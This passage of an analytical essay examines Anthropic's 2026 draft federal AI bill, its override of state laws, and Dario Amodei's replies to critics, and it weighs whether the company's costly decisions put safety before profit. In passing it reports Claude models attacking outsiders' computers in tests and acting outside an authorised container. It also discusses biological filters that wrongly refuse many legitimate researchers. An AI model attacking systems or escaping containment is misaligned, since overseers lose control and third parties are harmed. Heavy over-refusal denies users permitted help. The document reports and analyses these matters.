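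The medical-device law is also an awkward example because it blocks the kind of claim that Cimino had promised to preserve against AI companies. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the law's preemption clause barred common-law claims over the safety of a device that the agency had approved. Cimino presumably cited the law only to show that preemption is ordinary, which it is, but it also shows how far a preemption clause can reach once companies' lawyers argue over it.

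His political argument was better. He wrote that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a law that doesn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level. If their votes are essential, a bill with no preemption may not pass, and a modest override could be necessary to get any federal audits at all. But a company that expects to compromise usually starts by asking for more than it will accept. Anthropic started with a broad override in its own text, conceding this before anyone had offered it something in return.

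Mowshowitz thought Cimino's reply was better than a full defence of the clause but still unacceptable, because the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had set as its condition. He was right that the draft did not meet this condition. It improved on state law in some ways, especially on security and containment, but its self-certified evaluators and fixed rules fell well short of what the condition implied.

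### From "not precise enough" to a floor

Cimino promised to revise wording that was "not precise enough," including by giving states a role in setting evaluator standards. With that change, Illinois might have been able to define "demonstrated competence" and apply its definition to the evaluators that companies used under federal law. Cimino didn't offer to return disclosure or incident reporting to the states, so SB 53 would still have lost most of its force.

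Amodei moved further in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave an early outline of federal legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, evaluators with employee-like access, and limits on the speed of AI development. In a passage on preemption quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He added that obeying AI legislation shouldn't by itself protect a company from liability.

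This was a better offer than the September draft because the federal government would do more and the states would give up less. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with it. He would allow at most a very narrow override on frontier safety, although he sees room for federal preemption on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety. It would be much harder to persuade governors to accept his position, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's draft, which left child safety to the states but overrode their frontier safety laws.

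Amodei repeated this position in his December post, but "primarily" and "in most areas" allow exceptions. Cimino had named disclosure and incident reporting as the areas where common standards make sense, and Amodei hasn't said whether he would now let states exceed the federal rules there. If those two subjects are the exceptions, the new position would preserve Illinois's audits but not the core of SB 53.

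Anthropic had published no revised clause by 7 December, seven weeks after Cimino promised one. Amodei wrote that he wasn't sure the company would draft legislative language again. It might instead offer members of Congress an informal framework to use in their own bills, and support state and federal bills or seek to amend them, depending on how well they fit it. This makes the October promise harder to check, because a general principle doesn't specify where a state's power would end, though it may be a sensible way to work with legislators. The FRONTIER Act is a more immediate test, because its preemption clause would override the same three state laws. A company that wants a floor should be asking Obernolte and Trahan to change that clause.

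## Which mistakes did Amodei admit?

In October Amodei accepted fault for three of the nine things on Calvin's list: Anthropic's letter to Congress about Claude's hacking incidents, its remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and its draft bill. He admitted no mistakes in how fast the company builds AI or how it had changed its safety policy. In December he wrote that the bill went too far in overriding state laws and that he had never read it.

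### Calvin's list

Anthony Cimino's defence of the draft provoked Calvin into asking what kind of company Anthropic was. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), it bothered him that Anthropic had done a good deal over the previous year to speed itself up, while Amodei had recently called on the whole industry to slow down and warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. Calvin added that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's staff would have denounced it and treated them as proof of greed.

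Mowshowitz reprints the list and summarises Amodei's reply to each item.

| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer in October |
|---|---|
| Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business that began before he called for a slower pace |
| It made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends enormous amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research | The same |
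| Its new Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to slow or stop alone if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk | Defended as necessary for flexibility |
| It was the first company to write a second, weaker safety framework, with nothing binding on internal use of its models | Defended as necessary for flexibility |
| It told Congress that a misconfiguration explained Claude's attacks on outsiders, then walked this back | "Could have been handled better" |
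| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House's accords on superintelligence | "Could have been handled better" |
| It gave Congress a draft bill that would override much state law and make models very hard to block | "Could have been handled better" |

The complaint about a second framework matters legally. Anthropic wrote its "frontier compliance framework" to satisfy SB 53. That law lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. A company that keeps its firmer promises in a separate voluntary policy can break them without risking that fine. SB 53 also requires a framework to cover the internal use of models, so Calvin presumably meant that Anthropic had described its approach without committing to anything.

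His comparison with OpenAI is a fair test for double standards, though nobody can check how Anthropic's staff would have reacted. OpenAI has also developed its own chips and signed enormous computing deals, so those two items mostly show that Anthropic behaves like its main competitor. The letter to Congress is more telling, because a safety researcher at Anthropic would probably have harshly criticized a rival that explained away its model's attacks on strangers and then had to retract the explanation.

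Calvin was also more careful about the bill than the summaries of his post suggest. He acknowledged that it had good provisions and wrote that it "seems" to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch.

### The items he called ordinary business

Amodei didn't treat the first four items as lapses. He wrote that "a good fraction" of what Calvin criticised followed from a strategy Anthropic had held for years, and that the strategy works much better if the company is at the frontier. On that view, buying computing power is part of the safety plan.

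His other defence, that these things came before his call for a slower pace, is reasonable for the chips and the computing deals. A chip team needs years to produce anything, and a company can't easily cancel a contract just because its chief executive has changed his mind about how fast the industry should move.

The defence that the decisions were old is weaker for the two items about AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Growth like that comes from choices managers make every week. Amodei could slow this work tomorrow by giving it less computing power, without breaking any contract. He would probably reply that he had asked the whole industry to slow down, and that Anthropic would lose its influence if it slowed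 alone. That may be right, but it is a different defence from the age of the decisions.

### What "I take responsibility" refers to

Amodei admitted fault and rejected the main accusation in the same October post, so the contrasting headlines about it both have some basis. Constantin's article for The Next Web was headlined with the words "I take responsibility", while 凤凰网 reported that Amodei was hitting back and had lost his composure.

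Near the top of his reply, Amodei agreed that "some of the examples you cite were mistakes by Anthropic", without saying which, but disagreed with "the thrust" of Calvin's post. He returned to the mistakes only after listing nine costly decisions of his own. According to Mowshowitz, who printed the whole reply beneath his summary, Amodei then said that the last three items could have been handled better and took responsibility for them.

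The phrase covers only the letter, the remark and the bill from the list. It is not an admission that Anthropic puts winning ahead of safety.

All three items were things Anthropic had done before Calvin published his list, so Amodei was conceding more than a poor response to criticism. The Next Web's subheading describes a smaller concession, that Anthropic could have handled "some of the criticism better". The body of Constantin's article, which refers to "some of Calvin's points", is closer to Mowshowitz's account.

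"Handled better" is vague. Someone who thought the bill's terms were fine could use it to mean only that Anthropic should have explained them sooner. In October Amodei did not explain in detail what had been wrong with the text.

### How many mistakes are too many?

Amodei also argued, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the right number of errors is not zero, which explains how he could call the items mistakes and still be proud of the record. A company that makes thousands of decisions a year could avoid every mistake only by moving very slowly and saying almost nothing in public.

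The argument is sound for errors that fall in different directions. These three all leaned the same way. The letter made Claude look less dangerous, the remark gave a reason for staying ahead, and the bill would have made it harder for a government to stop a model. If each mistake had been equally likely to help or hurt Anthropic, the chance of all three helping would have been

½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, or 12.5%

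That is too high to prove a bias, and Calvin chose the examples. A critic has little reason to list mistakes that hurt the company. Testing for bias would require a full list of Anthropic's public errors over the year, including any that exaggerated a danger or proposed a stricter rule than the company intended. Still, three errors in the company's favour give Amodei good reason to ask how they happened before attributing them to a normal error rate.

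### Did he say that safety comes before profit?

Amodei claimed only that the nine decisions were "very costly to us commercially while having strong safety benefits", and that they "far outweigh" the things on Calvin's list. This is a claim about the balance of one year's decisions, and a company that gave up a great deal of money for safety nine times could still choose the money the tenth time. Amodei acknowledged that a reader could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the nine decisions.

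The stronger version partly reflects how others framed the dispute. 凤凰网 introduced the reply as an answer to the charge that safety was a cover for making money. Calvin did bring up greed in his comparison with OpenAI, but the nine items hardly mention money and are mostly about how fast Anthropic is moving and who could stop it. Evidence that the company has given up revenue therefore answers only part of his case, because a company can sacrifice profits and still be determined to build superintelligence first. 凤凰网 ended its article with a similar point, asking whether Anthropic would delay a model again when the model was stronger and the orders were bigger.

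### The letter and the remark

In its letter to Congress, Anthropic presented a misconfiguration and misaligned goals as if they were alternative explanations for Claude's attacks, but both can be present at once. A misconfiguration is a fault in the test set-up, such as an internet connection that should have been closed. Misaligned goals are aims in the model that its developer didn't want. An open connection explains how Claude could reach a stranger's computer, but not why Claude attacked it.

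The difference mattered to Congress because legislators who thought a setting was at fault would see less need for a new law. One member of Congress also complained that Anthropic, in its answers about the incidents, had not said how many times in the past year a model running inside the company had acted outside its authorised container.

Amodei's concession about the "second place" remark is odder, because he restated the idea behind it in the same reply. He wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. The two statements differ mainly in tone. He first said that safety work is impossible for a company that has fallen behind, and then that it has less influence. If he regretted anything about the remark, it was probably its bluntness or its timing, just after the White House had announced accords on superintelligence.

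### Why the bill matters most

The bill is the most damaging of the three concessions because Amodei's defence of the first four items depends on it. Hashim explains that Anthropic has said for years that leading in AI gives it influence in Washington, which it can use to argue for policies strong enough to prevent a catastrophe. This argument is part of the case for the chips, the computing deals and the automated research.

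Anthropic was using that seat when it gave Congress the draft. If the company races to influence the law, and then proposes a text that its chief executive says went too far in overriding the states, racing has done less for safety than he claimed. The draft would also have overridden most of SB 53, which weakens one reply Amodei could make, that he was also counting earlier successes such as SB 53 and one bad draft doesn't cancel them.

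### The draft he had not read

In December Amodei took responsibility for how broadly the bill would override state laws and for the way Anthropic had packaged the text. He had approved the project but never read the result, and seems to have left the details to his team.

This makes the company's statements in October look worse. The spokesperson told Politico, in a comment quoted by Bot Mutiny, that the bill "represents" proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June. Two days after Politico published the comment, Cimino said that Anthropic would change the preemption language "to better match the intentions of our AAIF framework" (the company's initials for the same proposals). If the clause needed changing to match the framework, it didn't represent the framework. Either nobody had compared the two documents closely, or people inside Anthropic disagreed about what the framework meant.

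Amodei could have read the 37-page draft in an afternoon at most, and by his own account few subjects matter more, although chief executives don't read most of what their companies send to legislators and a good lawyer would catch more faults in statutory language than he would. The draft set out when a court could require a developer to hold a model back. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of "the people who build it, and the societies that govern it", and that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

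Mowshowitz had written that the procedure for blocking a model "looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests". Amodei's admission makes that explanation less likely, because if he never saw the procedure, he probably didn't choose weak terms in private while asking for strong ones in public. The alternative is hardly better, though, for anyone worried about Anthropic as an institution. The policy team produced a text that suited the company in several places, and apparently those with the authority to stop it either didn't notice how far it was from what Amodei had been saying or didn't mind.

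It also affects how much his October apology was worth. If he still hadn't read the draft on 21 October, five days after the leak, he was taking responsibility for a document he knew only from other people's descriptions. That would help explain why he said so little about the draft.

Anthropic reviews its models before releasing them and publishes its policy for doing so. It should give a proposed law at least a simpler check. Before the company shares the text outside, one senior person could compare each clause with its published position, and a safety researcher not involved in the lobbying could assess whether the blocking procedure would work in a real emergency. Either would have had a good chance of catching the preemption clause.

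### How people responded

Mowshowitz called it "amazingly great" that Amodei had answered Calvin directly and asked everyone to do more of the same. He agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot in making the nine decisions, and he didn't think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". But he thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, had left the company little choice, which would make those decisions weaker evidence of its values.

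His broader view helps explain why people reacted so differently to the same concessions. He thinks Anthropic looks good to anyone who believes that AI safety is hard but mainly needs competent people who care about it. Such a person can read the letter and the bill as operational failures, which a well-meaning company can fix. Someone who thinks the problem is far harder would expect better letters to Congress to change very little.

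*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) took the second view about a month later. So8res is the online name of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Soares called Anthropic's communications "slimy", though he was not replying to the October post, and gave an example that wasn't on Calvin's list. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately.

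This looks like the same kind of fault as the letter to Congress. In both cases Anthropic gave a reassuring account, and someone closer to the facts, or the company itself, later contradicted it. Soares has a strong interest in making the company look bad, but Coxon was the best authority on Coxon's own reasons.

Soares also judges Anthropic by a different standard from Amodei's. Soares leaves open whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors, but insists that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that make the race seem necessary. Amodei had defended Anthropic by pointing to what it gave up in making its decisions. By Soares's standard, those sacrifices matter less than whether the company is doing everything it can to end the race, so a weak federal bill is a more serious failure than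 any computing deal.

Amodei conceded nothing to people who think Anthropic is too restrictive. He counted its strict biological safeguards among the company's achievements, although Constantin reports that he acknowledged that biologists joke about them and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point. 凤凰网 was more sympathetic to users, pointing out that filter refusals also hurt researchers with legitimate questions.

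### Which concessions led to a correction

Anthropic had walked back the letter before Calvin published his list, so Amodei's later apology added nothing to the correction. No one has reported a correction of the "second place" remark, and it is hard to see how it could be corrected while Amodei still holds the belief behind it.

The bill led to more admissions, but only about preemption. Cimino had promised to rewrite that clause three days before Amodei replied to Calvin. In November Amodei said federal rules should mainly be a floor, and the December post added an admission that the draft had gone too far.

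Neither man made a similar concession about blocking a dangerous model, which was the other half of Calvin's complaint. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Cimino accepted that the standard of proof shouldn't make the power unusable, but he offered only to continue the dialogue, and made much the same offer on the casualty threshold. In December Amodei defended the idea of making agencies justify themselves in court. Calvin and Anthropic still disagree about that part of the bill.

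Amodei promised to take part personally in the next round of legislation, which was the closest he came to offering a remedy for the unread draft. He did not name anyone who would check Anthropic's proposals before they went to Congress.

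## Did Anthropic's nine costly decisions put safety before profit?

Some of the nine decisions did put safety before profit. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits on how the American military could use Claude. The delayed release of its Mythos-class models and its strict biological safeguards are also fairly strong evidence, while the public benefit fund and Amodei's June essay are weak evidence. Together, the decisions show that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, at least while its revenue is growing very fast. They provide much less evidence about whether it would give up its place at the frontier.

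### When a costly decision counts as evidence

A decision is evidence of putting safety first if it cost the company something, a purely commercial company would probably have decided otherwise, and the safety benefit was real. The second condition is needed because companies with no special concern for safety also spend money on it. An airline that grounds a cracked plane loses a day's fares but avoids the risk of a crash, which would cost it far more.

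Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that Anthropic puts safety first and that it is an ordinary commercial company. A safety-first company would make a certain decision 90% of the time and a commercial one 10% of the time. After seeing the decision, the reader should put the chance that Anthropic is safety-first at

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

If a commercial company would have made the same decision 60% of the time, the answer is only

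0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The cost to the company could be identical in both cases.

Amodei argued that most of the ulterior motives suggested for these decisions are implausible, and he is right about several of them. The most plausible is concern for reputation, which could explain almost all nine decisions. Fortune reported that Anthropic's emphasis on trust and caution had helped it win large business customers, and quoted Amodei as saying, "Businesses value trust and reliability."

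In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. His strategy relies on good conduct attracting staff and customers. If it works, a safe decision costs less in the long run than it first seems to, so the nine decisions can't all be pure sacrifices.

That doesn't make Amodei insincere. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. It also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. This is a good answer to people who think the warnings are marketing. But an executive can sincerely fear a technology and still put winning ahead of safety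 when the two conflict.

| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Best rival explanation | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept two limits on military use of Claude | Pentagon business and a supply-chain designation | Loyalty of staff and customers | Strong |
| Delayed general release of Mythos-class models | Part of a lead of several months | Shortage of computing power; fear of blame for attacks | Fairly strong |
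| Strict biological safeguards | Refused requests and annoyed customers | Liability | Fairly strong |
| Refused customers controlled from China | Several hundred million dollars | Protection against copying | Moderate |
| Backed SB 53 and other state laws | Hostility from the White House | The laws required little that was new to it | Moderate |
| Backed chip export controls | Quarrels with Nvidia's chief executive and with officials | Harm to Chinese competitors | Moderate |
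| Published detailed risk reports | Staff time and embarrassment | Reputation; legal duties | Fairly weak |
| Called for a government power to block releases | Little so far | Reputation | Weak |
| Pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund | Nothing until the fund gives something away | Public image before a stock listing | Weak |

### The delayed release of Mythos

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April but offered it only to about 50 partners, who were to use it to find and fix security holes in important software. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic wrote that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against a general release. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

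The public got access on 9 June through Fable 5, which passed high-risk questions to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A second version, Mythos 5, lifted some of those safeguards for trusted partners, according to mythos.one, a personal wiki about the models.

In a passage Constantin quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Constantin's headline gives the delay as four months. From 24 February to 9 June is 15 weeks, or about three and a half months, but not all of that was a sacrifice, because developers need time to finish and test any new model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Anthropic had a model good enough to give to partners by 7 April, so the nine weeks from then until 9 June are a better measure of how long it held back a model it could have sold.

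Nine weeks still matters in this industry. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month to use for safety work when it most needs one. If that is right, nine weeks was a lot to give up.

**The benefit.** By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which also announced access for about 150 more organisations. The model found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser alone. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, wrote that open release would have given attackers a "cornucopia of zero-day exploits", meaning ways to attack flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos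 to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), and he expected such abilities to spread before long.

In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security holes. Defenders therefore had about six months from April before another developer's model came close. That time helped them, though a known flaw is still dangerous until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix.

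Mowshowitz argues that releasing the model would have caused chaos. If so, a purely commercial company might also have withheld it, for fear of lawsuits and of losing customers whose systems its product had broken into. That makes the decision weaker evidence that Anthropic put safety before profit. He compares it with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI acted on a vague worry, while Anthropic had evidence of thousands of specific flaws.

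The other explanation is a shortage of chips. Amodei has said that Anthropic planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, but that its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year. A company short of chips can't easily offer a large new model to everyone, and a delay would have cost Anthropic less than it would have cost a company with idle computers.

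But a shortage doesn't explain how Anthropic chose its partners. A company that was only short of chips would normally sell to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead picked organisations that maintain important software and offered them up to $100 million in free use. It also tied the general release to better cyber safeguards. The shortage probably made the decision easier without being the reason for it.

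Anthropic may have lost sales and prestige because of the delay, but its own researchers could use Mythos, the best model available, throughout those 15 weeks. Anthropic uses Claude to develop the next Claude, so this access was a more valuable part of its lead than the sales and prestige.

### Biological safeguards

Anthropic's newest general models refuse many questions about dangerous biology or pass them to a weaker model. Amodei gave two reasons in the reply that Mowshowitz reprints. The company had seen "concerning results" in uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. It had also seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons, and described some of them in a public threat report.

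The difficulty is that very few people who ask about viruses want to hurt anyone. Suppose a model receives five million biology questions a month, 50 of them from people trying to build a weapon. A filter that stops 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly stops 1% of the others would block

0.90 × 50 = 45 dangerous questions

0.01 × 4,999,950 ≈ 50,000 harmless ones

A filter that is right 99% of the time can still wrongly refuse about 1,100 questions for every dangerous one it stops, which helps explain why biologists joke about the safeguards.

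Running the filters also costs money. In a January 2025 paper, Anthropic's researchers reported that an early version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Later filters may be cheaper, but the company has to run them on every conversation they cover.

Society would probably accept this bargain. If each of the 50,000 wrongful refusals wasted $20 of somebody's time, the monthly bill would be $1 million. A pandemic that did $1 trillion of damage would be far milder than Covid-19, and the filter would be worth its cost if it cut the monthly chance of one by

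$1 million ÷ $1 trillion = one in a million

Anthropic doesn't get most of that benefit, though, because the filter that refuses some of its customers' requests protects everyone, including people who have never used Claude. A commercial company would therefore tend to choose a weaker filter than the public needs, which is the main reason to count this decision in Anthropic's favour.

Liability is the best alternative explanation for Anthropic's biological filters. No company wants its model to have helped start an epidemic, and Anthropic's main American competitors have biological safeguards too. Liability explains why Anthropic has filters, but not why they are stricter than those of competitors who face the same courts. Amodei's remark that competitors use this difference as a selling point against Anthropic suggests that the extra strictness loses customers.

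Anthropic has found a way to recover some of them. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the Mythos version relaxes the safeguards for researchers and security specialists whom the company has vetted. That is sensible, since a vaccine laboratory with a known address and a biosafety officer is a much smaller risk than an anonymous account. But vetting favours established institutions over graduate students and small start-ups, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page described access to an earlier version as open only to "a small set of vetted organizations". Most biologists with legitimate questions still face false refusals.

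### The dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its dispute with Anthropic became public the following February. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. The government would not accept any restrictions.

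On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to allow unrestricted use of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the government might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to meet military needs, or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both indispensable and too dangerous to keep. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

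This label is meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage American systems. It can keep a company's products out of defence work, including work by contractors who might otherwise be good customers. The government applied it under two laws, so the challenges went to different courts.

A federal judge in California issued an injunction against the government in March, and in August a federal court there found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

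The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, but the threats were serious. When Amodei refused, he couldn't know whether the government would only cancel the contract or also try to scare off every company that sold to the military. The fair way to judge his decision is by the considerable risk he could see that week.

A purely commercial company would probably have given in to the Pentagon. The Pentagon had three other suppliers, so a company could have told its staff, with some justification, that refusing wouldn't keep AI out of weapons. Reputation may have been a commercial reason to refuse, since Anthropic might have lost researchers and customers if it had abandoned limits it had publicly defended. But those losses were speculative, while the government had set a deadline for acting on its threats. Amodei's claim about rival explanations holds up best for this decision.

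The safety benefit is harder to establish. The military can use other companies' models for whatever Claude's terms forbid, so the refusal may have changed who supplies the software more than what the software does. But it forced a public argument about both uses, and other suppliers now know that they can refuse and what the consequences are. Although the decision is very good evidence of what Anthropic was willing to risk, it only modestly supports the claim that anyone is safer.

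On the same Tuesday that Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published the looser Responsible Scaling Policy that Calvin complained about and let its staff start using Mythos. The timing was awkward for the company's record, because Anthropic loosened a promise about its own conduct while holding firm against the government on its customers' conduct.

### Customers controlled from China

American AI companies generally don't offer their models inside China, and OpenAI cut off developers there in 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and stopped selling Claude to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, whether the ownership was direct or indirect. The ban covered, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

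Amodei says this cost "several hundred million" dollars at a time when that was a significant share of revenue. In October 2025 Anthropic put its revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year. If the loss was $300 million a year, it came to

$300 million ÷ $7 billion ≈ 4.3%

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. The same loss would now be about 0.4% of that, roughly a tenth of the share it was when Anthropic made the decision.

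The obvious rival explanation is that Anthropic wanted to prevent copying. A developer can train a cheaper model on the answers of a more expensive one, which is called distillation. In February, Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. A company that wanted only to protect its product would have good reason to turn such customers away.

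The ban is broader than the commercial motive requires, though, which supports Amodei. It covers even a Chinese-owned retailer that uses Claude to answer complaints and is not training a competitor. Anthropic's stated reason was that the Chinese government can compel companies under Chinese control to share data or help its security services.

It is less clear whether the ban made anyone safer. Determined users got in through fraudulent accounts, and GLM-5.3 still caught up with Mythos at hacking. The ban may have slowed Chinese developers somewhat. It also won Anthropic some credit in Washington, where few people criticize companies for being too strict with China.

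### The other five

**State laws.** Amodei wrote that Anthropic played "a key role" in SB 53 when supporting regulation was "politically perilous", and that it had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. Supporting regulation did carry political risk. 404 Media reported in October 2025 that the Trump administration's AI adviser had accused the company of using regulatory capture to impose "woke AI" on the public. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit a favoured company, usually by making them too expensive for its smaller competitors. SB 53 doesn't fit that description well, because its heaviest duties don't apply to smaller companies. But Anthropic already did most of what the law required, so supporting it was more of a political risk than a practical burden.

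In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls "are not enough". He asked a hostile administration to take the power to block Anthropic's own products, which took some nerve. But a proposal costs a company nothing until it becomes law, and the bill that Anthropic later drafted would have made the power hard to use. The essay is good evidence of Amodei's views in June, but it does little to show what the company will accept.

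**Chip export controls.** Anthropic supports limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, which put it in conflict with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Self-interest could also explain this support, since the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But OpenAI benefits from that just as much, and Mowshowitz notes that it has stopped supporting the controls. If they were simply good business for American developers, OpenAI should have kept backing them. The conflict with Nvidia did less damage than it might have, since Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

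**Public risk reporting.** Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview two months before the public could use it. A company interested only in sales would have little reason to describe the faults of a model it wasn't selling. But such reports also build trust with business customers, and SB 53 now requires some reporting from every large developer. Anthropic's reporting also has gaps. Under its policy, risk reports will cover models in internal use when they could pose significantly greater risks than its public ones. The February report came out the day staff began using Mythos, and readers have asked whether it should have mentioned the model. According to Mowshowitz, the outside evaluator METR has questioned the method behind one of the company's risk reports, though it agreed that the risk was low.

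Anthropic would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board could then add another 2% each time the company's value rose 50% above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). At the June valuation of $965 billion, the initial 5% would be worth about $48 billion, making it one of the largest philanthropic commitments in history.

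The pledge is still the weakest item on the list. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it controls the value until the fund gives it away. The later additions are optional. Amodei cited the pledge as a costly decision three days after Anthropic announced it, before the fund had given anything away.

The fund's purpose isn't really safety either. According to the announcement, research on AI safety will stay inside the company, and the fund might, for example, help workers who lose out to AI. The shares will not pay for lobbying or political donations. Helping displaced workers could do a great deal of good, but it doesn't make a model less dangerous.

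The timing of Anthropic's pledge to give at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund invites suspicion, because the company was preparing for a record stock listing and the public's view of AI was increasingly negative (Rao, 2026). In August, Amodei had rejected the idea that the industry could regain trust through "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" and said companies had to deliver real benefits (Fortune, 2026). If the fund pays out on a large scale, it will meet that standard.

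### Sacrifice at a company growing this fast

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, when it was $1.4 billion. The filing also says that revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Working backwards from $17 billion gives

$17 billion ÷ 1.47 ≈ $11.6 billion in the second quarter

$11.6 billion ÷ 2.44 ≈ $4.7 billion in the first

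Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the April-to-June quarter, while it was withholding Mythos from the public. Fable 5 was on general sale for only about three days of that quarter before its withdrawal in June. Investors raised their valuation of the company from $380 billion in February to $965 billion by June, even while it was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

These figures show that none of the nine decisions came close to threatening Anthropic's business. The company had more demand than its computers could serve, so it could turn some customers away without much harm. The decisions may still have cost it money. Anthropic might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, and losing a lead can hurt a company long after the quarter in which it happens.

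The $567 million operating loss that Anthropic reported for the third quarter also doesn't show that it put safety before profit. The company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power, the kind of spending that Calvin had put on his own list.

A further difficulty is that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, as CA23 points out even though it otherwise argues against the company's strategy. Anthropic's leaders seem to agree. If they think money and a strong market position make AI safer, they can repeatedly choose the profitable option without feeling that they have put profit first. Only decisions where safety and growth clearly conflict can show which one they prefer, and rapid growth has made those conflicts milder.

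Conflicts between safety and profit may become sharper. The filing discloses about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and the company will have to earn a great deal to meet them. A nine-week delay would be much harder to accept in a year when sales were flat and those bills were due.

### Misuse and loss of control

Amodei anticipated the objection that much of his list concerns misuse (harm that people do with a model) and little concerns loss of control. The objection is correct. The Mythos delay, the biological safeguards, the military limits, the China ban and the chip controls all restrict who can use powerful AI or what they can do with it. The fund addresses neither danger. The state laws, the essay and the risk reports do deal with loss of control, but they involve disclosing risks or accepting future rules, and none has held back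 Anthropic's research.

Anthropic delayed Mythos longer over the risk that outsiders would misuse it than over the risk that the model itself would misbehave. In February, the company held the model back from staff for 24 hours to check whether it behaved as intended, which it had never done before an internal release, and it did more testing of this kind afterwards. Concern about misuse kept Mythos from the public for weeks.

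Some of this imbalance is reasonable. Anthropic had direct evidence that Mythos could break into other people's software, and it knew how to respond. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether a model would resist its developer's control. But the imbalance also matches the company's interests. Misuse safeguards drive away some customers, while serious precautions against loss of control might require Anthropic to use its best models less in its own research, which its lead depends on.

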